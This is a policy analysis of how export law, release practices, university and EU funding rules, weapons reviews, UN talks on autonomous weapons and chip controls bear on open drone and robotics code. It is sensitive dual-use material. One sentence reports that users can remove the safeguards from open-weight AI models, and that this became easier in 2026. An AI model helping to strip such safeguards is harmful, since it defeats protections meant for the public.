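These rules apply mainly to Americans and people in the United States. A Ukrainian company can hire European engineers who know ArduPilot as well as Americans do, and an armed group will not apply for permission. The rules probably affect American companies and universities most, because they sign contracts, keep records and have a lot to lose from a prosecution.

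### The Wassenaar list, the European Union and China

The international counterpart to the American exemption for published software is the Wassenaar Arrangement's General Software Note, which excludes software "in the public domain", meaning that people may obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Ordinary copyright conditions, including copyleft licences such as ArduPilot's, do not disqualify software. The note also excludes certain mass-market software that shops sell to anyone and buyers can install themselves. The Arrangement does not bind exporters, so each member state has to put the agreed lists into its own law.

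The European Union does this through Regulation 2021/821, which repeats the note at the start of its list of dual-use items. A developer in Munich can publish navigation code that would otherwise match an entry on the list. However, the note exempts software only from the list. Article 4 is a catch-all for unlisted items, including those intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo, and it does not repeat the exemption. A European authority could argue that it may block a particular transfer of public software to such a country. Blocking the transfer would make little difference if the recipient could download the same file.

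Article 8 of the EU regulation covers technical assistance with listed dual-use items. A provider needs authorisation if the authorities warn that the items are meant for one of the uses in Article 4, and a provider who already knows this must tell the authorities. Passing on public information is exempt. A European could therefore be free under this regulation to explain public code to a foreign engineer, while an American who did the same for a weapon would need approval. The regulation does not cover weapons themselves, which member states control under separate national laws.

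China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers technologies, services and related technical data as well as goods, and has no general exemption for published software. China also restricts exports of some drones and their parts, and since 2023 it has barred exporters from knowingly selling civilian drones for military purposes, even if the drones are not on its control list. In principle, the law gives the Chinese government more room than the US government has to stop a company from posting code or model weights. But Chinese companies have published the weights of some of the world's best open models, so the government has evidently not used that power to stop open release.

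### Attempts to control AI software and weights

In January 2020 BIS began controlling exports of a narrow kind of AI software for analysing satellite and aerial images. The control applied only to software with a graphical interface that helped a user mark examples of an object, such as a vehicle, train a neural network on them, and then find the same object in other images. The software also had to use specified methods to adjust the examples for size, colour and rotation. Exporters needed a licence to send it to any country except Canada.

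This control described a training process similar to the one behind the vision models in Ukrainian and Russian drones, but it would have done little to stop the use of those models. YOLO and similar programs did not match the full description, and published software was exempt. The government could control a particular commercial product much more easily than the general method of training a network to recognise objects.

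In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to extend export controls to trained AI models. It issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, those that had taken more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open one. A company could therefore have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights. Each stronger open release would also have raised the threshold above which closed models needed a licence.

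The exemption fits the idea of marginal risk, because refusing a licence achieves little when the buyer can download an equivalent model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

The administration that wrote the rule had earlier advised against limiting the wide availability of open weights, in a report that Dahlgren quotes. But the report also found too little evidence to decide whether open models carried more marginal risk than benefit. Dahlgren also doubts that a threshold based on computing power captures what a model can do. This is a particular problem for weapons, since the small vision models in attack drones fall many orders of magnitude below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

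The ENFORCE Act, which a House committee approved in May 2024, would have given the government clearer powers to control exports of AI systems, including open ones, but it did not become law. As of August 2026, section 734.7 still exempted published model weights on the same terms as any other published technology or software. BIS's main change to drone controls that year, the January revision of entry 9A012, loosened them. The bureau argued that features which once gave armies an advantage had become cheap and widely available to consumers.

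### Is code speech?

Any American rule requiring permission to publish code raises a constitutional objection. Under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that let officials block speech before anyone has heard it. An export licence for publication would work this way.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley in the 1990s, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department then treated encryption as a munition and told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations.

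In 1999, two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed with Bernstein. They objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not provide for adequate court review. But the full court decided to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. The 1999 opinion is therefore not binding precedent, although people often cite *Bernstein* as if it had settled the matter. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in a similar case, *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision stands.

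More recent cases concern Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. The State Department ordered it to take files down in 2013, and the resulting lawsuit was settled in 2018. Responsibility for many such files then passed to the Commerce Department, which added the firearms exception to section 734.7 in January 2020.

New Jersey made it a crime to distribute printable gun files to people in the state who are not registered or licensed as gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed and a gun-rights group challenged the law, but in February 2026 the Third Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. Krause (2026) wrote for the court in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment covers some code, but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use".

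The court did not decide that all the company's files were purely functional. The files ranged from text documents about gun laws to files that a machine could use directly, and the complaint did not explain which were which or what they expressed. The trial judge had invited the plaintiffs to add those details, but they declined. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), an article in a University of Richmond law journal, the ruling establishes a five-factor test for deciding when the First Amendment applies to code.

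According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, depending on how expressive judges find the code. Defense Distributed (2026) sees the decision as a threat and, in its request for more time to appeal, objected to having to show "expressiveness" file by file. In August, it asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*).

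Under the Third Circuit's approach, an open autopilot such as ArduPilot would probably have a better claim to protection than a file of instructions for a 3D printer, because engineers read its source code, discuss it and learn from it. A model's weights are harder to defend as speech because nobody reads them for their meaning, although researchers do study them. A court can uphold a restriction even on a program that the First Amendment covers, if the government has a good enough reason and has drawn the rule narrowly. The control on defence services is easier to defend than a licence requirement for publishing, since it concerns work for a particular client.

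### Whether to narrow the exemption

The best reason to narrow the exemption is that an American company may need a licence to sell a navigation program to one French customer, but by publishing the same program it can give it to every army and armed group in the world without one. Nobody can recall published code, so the government can keep it from a hostile user only by acting before publication. The exceptions for encryption and gun files show that the government can exclude a defined category without abolishing the exemption.

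The difficulty is defining a category that includes military software but excludes civilian robotics. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines how easily one state can tell whether another is using general AI models for civilian or military purposes, and rates this as "very low" for algorithms and somewhat better for computing power. The paper is about mistrust between states, not licensing, but an official writing a control list would face much the same problem. For example, the Munitions List entry on swarming is meant for military drones but also seems to describe a search for a lost hiker.

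A wider control would also be hard to reconcile with how open projects work. Under the arms regulations, showing controlled technical data to a foreigner inside the United States already counts as an export. If an autopilot lost its exemption, its maintainers might have to check the nationality of thousands of contributors before letting them see the code. Companies could hire lawyers and continue development in private, but volunteers would be more likely to stop or move the project to another country.

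Dahlgren compares restrictions on open models to the Cold War controls on public-key cryptography. The government later repealed those controls, and the technology now underpins online banking and commerce. The comparison is a fair warning that controls can hold back useful technology, but it does not prove that every control on software would fail the same way. Encryption protects almost everyone who uses the internet, while a program for coordinating attacks by armed drones has few civilian users.

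A narrow exception modelled on the one for gun files would therefore be easier to justify than a broad one. It might cover complete, ready-to-install software for assigning targets among armed drones. But developers seldom publish such software. Auterion, for example, keeps its terminal guidance private. The code that armies take from public repositories is mostly for general flight control and object recognition, which a narrow exception would not cover.

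## What researchers can do before and at release

Export law does not restrict most published robot code, so its developers largely decide who can have it. They can choose among options between posting everything and posting nothing, a range that Righetti and Boulanin describe as a continuum of openness. Most of these options have to be in place before publication, while the developers still control every copy.

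### Between full publication and none

Suppose a laboratory has written a program that lets a small drone explore a collapsed building by camera, without satellite signals. It wrote the program for rescue teams, but soldiers who have to clear buildings would find it useful too. The laboratory has these options:

| Option | Who must act | What it can prevent | Cost to honest users | Does it survive copying? |
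|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Nobody | Nothing | None | There is no restriction to lose |
| Removing details | The authors, before they submit the work | Quick reuse by people who cannot fill the gap | The work is harder to check and repeat | Yes, until someone works out the missing part |
| Staged release | The developers, who must also watch for misuse between stages | Early misuse of the most capable version | A wait | No, each stage is permanent |
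| Gated access | The developers or the repository host, who must check applicants | Anonymous downloads | Paperwork, delays and some refusals | No, one leaked copy is enough |
| Reduced functions | The developers | Ready-made use of the missing function | They lose the function too | Yes, until someone writes it again |
| Technical safeguards | The developers or the manufacturer | Some forbidden uses, such as flights in closed areas | False alarms and blocked legitimate uses | Seldom in open code, more often in a locked product |
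| No publication | The laboratory | Reuse by outsiders | They get nothing | Yes, unless someone leaks or steals the code |

Removing details works best when they are hard for others to work out. In 2022, researchers who had studied how people could misuse AI for drug discovery published the general logic of their experiment but not the full details. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that other academics do the same. The drone laboratory could publish its method and results but leave out settings that took months of test flights to find, although other scientists would be less able to check the work. A related technique, differential privacy, adds random noise to data so that researchers can study the whole set without learning about any one person in it. It protects people whom a robot has filmed, but it would not stop anyone from training a weapon's vision software on the data.

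Staged release depends on developers noticing misuse between the stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in successively larger versions during 2019. Boulanin and colleagues report that the company had tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 mainly for malware and misleading political content, and was surprised by other misuses, including spam for a dubious medical product. OpenAI could detect misuse of GPT-3 quickly because it ran that model on its own computers. The developers of an open autopilot learn about misuse from wreckage and news reports, perhaps years later, so they would learn very little from a pause of a few months.

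The laboratory could also remove some of the program's functions before release, for instance by publishing a version that controls one drone but not ten. A defence ministry's engineers could restore the missing function, but a small armed group might have nobody who could. Rescue teams would also lose the function, and many have no programmers to restore it.

Technical safeguards are strongest when a manufacturer controls the finished machine. Geofencing keeps a drone out of chosen areas, such as the airspace around an airport. Boston Dynamics has developed ways to detect when someone has armed one of its robot dogs or fired a weapon from it, and when there is gunfire nearby. A gunfire detector might also go off on a robot that police had sent to look for casualties, and Boulanin and colleagues found that companies struggle to design safeguards that do not interfere with ordinary use. Some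 companies told them that they avoid publishing details of their safeguards because this would help people get around them. An open project publishes those details with the rest of its code, and anyone who can change the program can remove the safeguard. Users can also remove the safeguards in open-weight models, which became much easier in 2026, according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

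The laboratory can release different parts of its work on different terms. For example, it could publish the paper and the code for a single drone, but give the code for several drones only to people it has vetted.

### How the University of Zurich gates its drone code

Agilicious, a four-rotor research drone with its own software, is an example of gated access. Its project page calls it "completely open-source and open-hardware", but anyone who wants the code has to ask for it. The University of Zurich's Robotics and Perception Group, led by Davide Scaramuzza, has developed Agilicious since 2016, used it in more than 30 papers and flown it at up to 70 kilometres an hour.

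Halfacree reported on the electronics site Hackster that the group originally planned to release the design files and code under version 3 of the GPL. Instead, the University of Zurich's *License* limits the software to researchers whom the university has explicitly approved, and only for their own academic, non-commercial work. They need Scaramuzza's written permission to share the software or any improvements they make to it, even with another research group at their own institution. The request form, *Agilicious Request*, has fields for an institution, an e-mail address and a file upload.

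The university can end the agreement with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it has evidence of a violation. The researcher must then uninstall the software and destroy every copy, including improved versions. The university has no obvious way to check this but, unlike the maintainers of ArduPilot, it knows whom it gave the code to.

The licence does not mention weapons or security, and it defines academic work by whether it is done for profit. A start-up that builds rescue drones would not qualify. An air force academy doing unpaid research on drone tactics might, although the university could still turn it down. The terms therefore protect the university's commercial interests at least as clearly as they protect against misuse. In 2019, when the group took part in a drone race sponsored by the arms company Lockheed Martin, Scaramuzza said in UZH News' *AlphaPilot Challenge* that the company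 would have to license any source code it wanted. Under this kind of gated access, the university can still choose to allow military use.

The Robotics and Perception Group has made different choices for other software. It put its earlier *RPG Quadrotor Control Framework*, which controls four-rotor drones, on GitHub under the MIT licence. For Swift, a racing drone that beat human champions, it published an outline of the program's steps but withheld the full source code because of possible misuse. The published account still describes the neural network and the reward, and the main training run took 50 minutes on one workstation. An experienced team could probably rebuild much of the system from this account, though it would also need a suitable drone and real test flights.

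Scaramuzza told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2023) that researchers who publish open code have a responsibility "to be sure it is not directly applicable to misuse", but he has acknowledged that this gives them little control. When the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems released a video of Lanius, an attack drone that finds its way through buildings, he and his team were shocked by how closely it resembled their own work. He said in Swissinfo's *Swiss researchers warn about autonomous weapons* that Elbit used similar algorithms but that his Zurich laboratory had no contact with the company and had transferred no technology to it. He pointed out that most papers are free to read and that researchers take their knowledge with them when they change jobs, sometimes to an arms company. Elbit's engineers could have found much of any information they needed from the laboratory in its published papers.

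### Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap

Scaramuzza also said that Switzerland had no structured process for deciding what to withhold, so each laboratory decides alone. Righetti and Boulanin want the whole field to address this, and propose a four-part roadmap.

Righetti and Boulanin begin with education, because most technical universities do not teach students about dual use. Ethics courses, where they exist, are often taught separately from engineering, and students may see them as irrelevant. The two propose discussing misuse in core courses, for example while a class designs a robot for a particular task. Teachers would need training first, but a single university could start without waiting for national rules.

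The second part is to reward researchers for assessing risk. A funding agency could require an assessment before it pays for a project, and a professional body such as the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society could supply checklists. Journals could treat a serious risk assessment as a scientific contribution and send it for peer review. Righetti and Boulanin suggest awards as an easier first step, since mandatory rules need a consensus that may be hard to reach. Heads of laboratories could ask their students how someone might misuse a project.

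Moderating high-risk material is the most contentious part of the proposal. Professional bodies would sort robotics work into risk levels, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle microbes. Low-risk work would need no screening or gating, medium-risk work would need some, and high-risk work would need further precautions. Mainstream conferences and journals would reject work in the "unacceptable" category. People seeking gated code would prove their identity through a trusted source and state what they wanted the code for. A committee would also record real cases of misuse so that the risk levels were based on more than guesswork.

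The last part is to agree on red lines, meaning uses that roboticists refuse to support. Individuals and companies could start by putting their own limits into terms of use, which would give them grounds to withdraw access, refuse software updates or sue. But their competitors need not adopt the same limits. Swissinfo's *Swiss army uses drone technology. Should we worry?* reports that ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of four-legged inspection robots, bans armed military use in its contracts, while the US company Ghost Robotics launched a similar robot with a sniper rifle. A rule that the whole field accepted would avoid this problem, but researchers disagree about military work as much as everyone else does.

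Righetti and Boulanin themselves warn that laboratories, companies or governments might use moderation as an excuse to close off research for their own purposes, and they want clear rules to prevent this. In IEEE Spectrum, they write that losing open access to resources such as arXiv, GitHub and ROS would be "devastating to the robotics field". They also hope that voluntary measures will make governments less likely to impose cruder ones.

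The roadmap is a proposal, and Righetti and Boulanin offer no evidence on how much misuse any part of it would prevent. Education and awards would cost little and do little damage if they failed. Screening and gating could affect misuse more directly, but most of the burden would fall on honest researchers.

### How far the comparison with biology holds

Righetti and Boulanin take two of their models from biology. In the first, the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, screen submissions for material that could endanger health or security. Robotics papers usually appear on arXiv, which has no comparable screening. In the second model, companies that make DNA to order commonly ask customers to identify themselves and explain what the DNA is for.

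The customer check is hard to apply to software. A DNA company sells a physical product, so a customer who already knows a dangerous sequence still needs someone to make the molecule. Someone who has downloaded a navigation program has the finished product and can copy it for others. The closest equivalent in robotics is a hardware seller such as Holybro, which makes buyers of its flight controllers accept restrictions on military use. A code repository has much less control, especially if the same code is already available elsewhere.

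Biologists also have a clearer idea of what to look for, since a DNA company can compare an order with a list of known sequences from dangerous organisms. Nobody has a comparable list for robot code, and the program that guides a rescue drone through a collapsed building may be identical to the one that guides an attack drone.

Another difference is that international law bans biological weapons but allows states to arm themselves with drones. A DNA company can therefore refuse anyone who wants to make a biological weapon. But if the Ukrainian army applied for access to a gated program and truthfully gave its purpose as defence against Russia, the maintainers would need a policy on which armies to accept, and most volunteer projects would probably rather not write one.

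Cheap drones and free software are easy to get, which makes misuse more likely in robotics than in biology. It also makes gating less effective, because an applicant whom one project turns away can use another's code. Drones can kill many people, but each further attack needs more drones, whereas a pathogen can spread by itself long after its release. Preventing a single misuse could therefore justify a great deal of inconvenience for biologists.

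Screening papers would transfer more easily from biology to robotics. A reviewer could read a robotics paper before publication and ask the authors to leave out a detail, as a biology preprint server might. Large software projects are harder to screen because they change constantly, often in small steps that each look harmless. If a server rejected a paper, its authors could still post it on their own website, which is a problem in biology too.

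Biology is therefore a better model for checking hardware buyers and a few finished, high-risk packages than for screening robot code in general. But it shows that researchers in a field can ask about misuse before publication and still publish most of their work.

### Small companies, universities and conferences

Each of these measures needs someone with the time and knowledge to carry it out. In a joint project of SIPRI and the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, Boulanin and colleagues consulted more than 200 experts between 2022 and 2025. They held roundtables with companies and professors and ran five workshops for graduate students. They acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal, so it is more useful for identifying problems than for measuring them.

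Small and medium-sized companies make up most of Europe's AI industry, and those consulted said that dual use was seldom a top priority. A large AI company can hire specialists in security or biology to examine a model, while a small one usually has nobody in that role. The companies consulted asked for checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen the people who use their products. Even a small drone maker could use a basic check to spot a suspicious order, although it would not detect a buyer with a convincing cover story.

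Much university research is theoretical, and doctoral students at the workshops said it took quite some imagination to see how anyone could misuse it. The risk is clearer in applied research. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a new algorithm for controlling a drone swarm, which becomes available to armed forces and criminals as soon as its author posts it on GitHub.

Large universities often have a review board that could advise the author of such an algorithm, but the author usually has to approach the board. Researchers, especially junior ones, reportedly often do not, sometimes even when the rules require it. Universities promote researchers for their publications and do not reward them for assessing misuse, so a doctoral student who spends three months on a risk review may see another group publish first. Boulanin and colleagues name New York University, Delft, Umeå and Tallinn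 among the few universities that have tried to make responsible innovation part of ordinary teaching.

Conferences could change these incentives, because researchers depend on them to publish their work. Machine learning conferences have gone further than robotics conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the wider effects of their work. It later replaced this requirement with a checklist, and reviewers can refer a paper for a separate ethics review. Its code of ethics also excludes research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. That rule would exclude very little of the software that armies reuse, because the research behind it, such as work on camera navigation, usually has a different main goal.

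Righetti and Boulanin find that roboticists have no comparable incentive to assess risks before they present their work at a conference. They suggest requiring an assessment for papers on high-risk applications. Authors would be assessing their own work and would have an interest in finding little risk, so the rule's value would depend on whether reviewers knew enough about weapons to challenge them. Authors may also have posted their code by the time of the conference. A funder can ask about risks years earlier, before any code is written.

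### University bans and the EU's civilian-only rule

Several German universities have a "civil clause" that bars them from military research, or from research with a strong dual-use side. Boulanin and colleagues report that Germany began to reconsider the clause after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukrainian forces relied heavily on modified civilian technology, and several European countries became less worried about the military use of civilian research.

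A civil clause governs what a university works on and who pays for it, but not who uses the results. A university with such a clause could post swarm software for rescue teams under the MIT licence, and any army could download it. Without the clause, the university might develop similar software for its own defence ministry under a contract that kept the code secret. The clause lets academics stay out of weapons work, which many of them value, but it could also lead them to publish more code that armies can use.

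The European Union's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has had a similar rule, funding only work with a civilian focus. It has still funded dual-use research. For example, it helped pay for recent work by Scaramuzza's group on racing several drones at once. The researchers intended the work for civilian and sporting uses, but they acknowledged that tight formation flying could have other applications and discouraged harmful ones.

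In July 2025 the European Commission proposed that the next programme, due to run from 2028 to 2034, allow dual-use projects. Ministers discussed dual use, security and defence, among other topics, over the following months (Council of the EU, 2026), and the member states agreed on most of their position on June 26, 2026. The European University Association (EUA, 2026) reports that their text makes "dual-use by design" a principle for the whole programme. It would also let the European Innovation Council, which funds new technologies and companies, support purely defence projects, up to a spending cap.

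Universities strongly opposed the defence-only projects. The EUA wants to confine dual-use work to clearly identified calls for proposals, with strong safeguards, so that the rest of the programme stays civilian. This would help open research, because roboticists would know when applying whether a project had a military side and could plan what to publish. It will be harder for them to know this if dual use runs through the whole programme.

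Other EU bodies are moving in the same direction as the member states. EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU launched a €100 million call to expand defence businesses as it extended research funding to defence. European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) previewed a study in November that urges the EU to consider prioritising dual-use technologies in its next long-term budget. The European Parliament's research committee adopted its own position that month and asked for a €200 billion budget, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final law.

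Supporters of the change can point to Ukraine's experience and to the artificial division the present rule creates within robotics. But military funding could bring secrecy. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that university laboratories may come under military classification rules, and that governments may restrict publication and researchers' travel. A laboratory that now posts its code for rescue teams might then have to withhold it.

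The EU could use its funding to make researchers think about release earlier. The Commission already has guidance to help applicants assess ethical problems, including misuse and weaponisation. Righetti and Boulanin find that such guidance is usually very general, seldom addresses robotics and is little known among roboticists. A version for robotics could ask applicants which parts of the code they intend to publish, who might misuse them and what they would withhold. Answering would take honest researchers a few hours, and they would have to do it before they had any code to post.

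## Controlling weapons, chips and military buyers instead of code

Rescue drones and attack drones can run the same code, but a drone with a warhead is plainly a weapon. This is the best argument for leaving code open and regulating what people build with it. Open Robotics took roughly this position when it kept ROS free for any use and encouraged its users to press lawmakers for rules on armed robots.

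### Legal review of new weapons

One such rule is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Suppose an army wants to fit the turbine inspector's drone with an explosive charge and a version of YOLO it has trained to recognise armoured vehicles. Its lawyers first establish what the drone can do and how soldiers would use it. They check whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They then ask whether the drone would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. To answer, they need test results, such as how often the model mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle at dusk. They might approve the drone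 for open country without civilians and reject it for towns.

The review covers the finished weapon, including any ArduPilot or YOLO code in it, and places no requirements on surveyors who use the same code. But software changes much faster than the weapons the drafters had in mind in 1977. Ukrainian developers retrain their vision models when the enemy changes its camouflage, and each new version may make different mistakes. An army that retrains a model every week cannot wait months for its lawyers to review each version, so somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to need a new review.

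States also review their own weapons, and the Protocol does not require them to publish the results or admit an inspector. Russia has joined the Protocol, so it must review the V2U, the drone that probably chooses its own targets, but outsiders cannot make it show that it has. The United States has not joined and reviews weapons under its own policy. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, calls the reviews a legal obligation under Article 36. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey, which is also outside the Protocol, told UN negotiators in September 2026 that each state would conduct reviews in line with its own obligations.

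### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Turkey was speaking at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted its report on September 4, 2026.

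*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by Aurel Sari for EJIL: Talk!, quotes the experts' definition, which covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The group's chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had declined to base it on the design's purpose. This suits open software, because nobody has to work out what thousands of contributors intended.

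The chair also said, much as the Pentagon's directive does, that a weapon still meets the definition if soldiers name only a class of targets, such as armoured vehicles, and the software decides which ones to attack.

Sari thinks the wording may cover more than governments intended. Earlier drafts included only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, which would have left out a military weather station that only sends data to a missile battery. Under the new wording, a sensor or a computer program might count as part of a weapon system because it could supply targeting data, and an army might then have to review it under Article 36. An open vision model on an army's server could be such a component. The state that connected it to a weapon would have to review it, since Article 36 does not bind the model's publishers.

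The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), does not mention civilian research. It would have states take its prohibitions into account when they design and develop autonomous weapons, and an open autopilot is not a weapon. Turkey wanted this to be clearer and, before the group adopted the final report, declared its understanding that nothing in the report affects legitimate research and development or obliges anyone to share source code or training data. No other delegation spoke against this, but one state's declaration protects researchers less than an agreed exemption would.

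The December draft also contained a clause that would have been especially useful for controlling weapons instead of code. States were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, with a small exception for training and countermeasures. The chair dropped the clause on September 3. He said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing obligations, according to the automatic transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026).

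Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss. Armenia regretted that the text did not cover the transfer of such weapons or their diversion to someone other than the approved buyer. India raised diversion again that afternoon and thought that most delegations shared its concern, according to another United Nations transcript. Diversion is one of the main ways an armed group could get a weapon built for an army.

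Negotiators cut more provisions on the final day. Xinhua's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers and pushed through deletions faster than small delegations could follow. The two countries removed requirements that autonomous weapons work predictably and reliably, and that a person review AI-identified targets before an attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked governments to keep the requirements on predictability and reliability, which its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats as essential to meaningful human control. The same paper argues that even the July draft was too weak, because it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

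### What the Review Conference decided in November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty based on these elements. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an "instrument", and that governments will decide later whether it should be binding. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

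*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m., the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

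Russia had given its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September. It said that existing law already covered these weapons fully, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria had warned at the same meeting that another mandate for discussion would not settle the outstanding issues.

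The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The experts now have to produce an actual instrument, which was not their task before. But the consensus rule has not changed, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. A treaty made elsewhere could be stricter, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons could stay out of it.

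### Armed groups and the EU AI Act

A treaty would affect armed groups only indirectly. The law of war binds them when they are parties to a conflict, but a group that bombs a market on purpose is already breaking that law. Such a group has no lawyers to review its weapons and takes no part in treaty talks. States would have to stop it through policing, border checks and secure stockpiles.

The ICRC warns that armed groups may acquire or modify autonomous weapons and use them for crime or terrorism. If armies built fewer such weapons, there would be fewer to steal or resell. But a treaty on what armies may build would not stop a group from buying a camera drone and adding a published vision model.

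The EU AI Act sets binding rules, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a ministry or a private company. If a company sells the same recognition program to an army and a police force, the Act still applies to the police version. Lawmakers explained in the preamble that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is the better framework for military AI. After November 2026, international law still has no binding rules specific to autonomous weapons.

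The exclusion also limits what the Act can do about open code. If a developer in Munich publishes a navigation program and a foreign army later puts it in a drone, that use brings neither the developer nor the army under the Act. Extending the Act to military systems would cover European armies and their suppliers, but not the Russian factories or Middle Eastern armed groups that download the same program.

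### American chips in Russian drones

Software can be copied for free, but every drone needs its own processor. CSIS counted 705 AI-relevant components recovered from Russian drones. US companies had supplied 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory hardware.

These figures show how much Russia depends on foreign chips. Its engineers can download YOLO in minutes, but they need a small, efficient processor to run it in flight, and Russian industry does not make good substitutes in large numbers. If it did, Russia would have little reason to keep buying parts from companies whose governments are trying to cut it off.

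The count is also evidence that some chips get past the export controls. The United States and the European Union have restricted sales of such electronics to Russia since 2022, and processors and memory chips are in the top tier of their joint list of items to keep out of Russian weapons. Often, a trading company in a third country buys the chips legally and sends them on to Russia.

Investigators can tell from a recovered chip who made it, but not which dealer sold it to Russia. Some of the 705 components may have come from stocks Russia bought before the war, or from ordinary appliances, so the count does not prove that any American company broke the law. Losing American processors would also not ground 57 percent of Russia's drones, because a drone manufacturer could replace some of those processors with Chinese ones, although it might have to redesign the circuit board and adapt the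 software.

### Why small chips are harder to control

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips based on their performance. Under its October 2023 rules, a chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores roughly 16,000. A drone module that performs 100 trillion such operations per second scores 800, which is far below the threshold but ample for a small vision model.

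A government could lower the threshold to 800, but the limit would then cover the graphics cards in many gaming computers. It would still miss the cheapest drone chips, because the software that keeps a chosen vehicle in view needs very little computing power.

Data-centre chips have other features that make them easier to control. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, a handful of companies design them, and customers install them by the thousand in buildings that use huge amounts of electricity. Onboard chips cost tens or hundreds of dollars, and distributors sell them for security cameras, farm machines and warehouse robots. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025. If each had needed a module weighing 100 grams with its packaging, the month's supply would have weighed 220 kilograms and fitted in a van.

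Some proposals would require data-centre chips to confirm their location regularly over the internet. That would not work for a drone chip that never goes online, and a chip that ran only when connected would be useless to a rescue team in a collapsed building.

Governments can still control small chips by destination, as they do with Russia. A camera maker in Spain can buy a module freely, while a dealer who ships the same module to Moscow needs a licence that the authorities will almost certainly refuse. These controls place little burden on most civilian users. Even when they do not stop deliveries to Russian factories, they make the chips more expensive and the deliveries less reliable. They would hardly affect an armed group that needs twenty modules, because it can buy them in small shops or take them out of other products.

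### Customer checks by sellers

Controls by destination depend on sellers knowing who their customers are. Holybro, which refuses to sell its flight controllers for weapons, asks buyers to accept its restrictions before they pay. A more thorough check would compare the order with the customer's business. The US Commerce Department's guidance for exporters lists warning signs, such as a buyer who will not say what a product is for or a shipping agent named as the final recipient. It also warns sellers against avoiding inconvenient facts.

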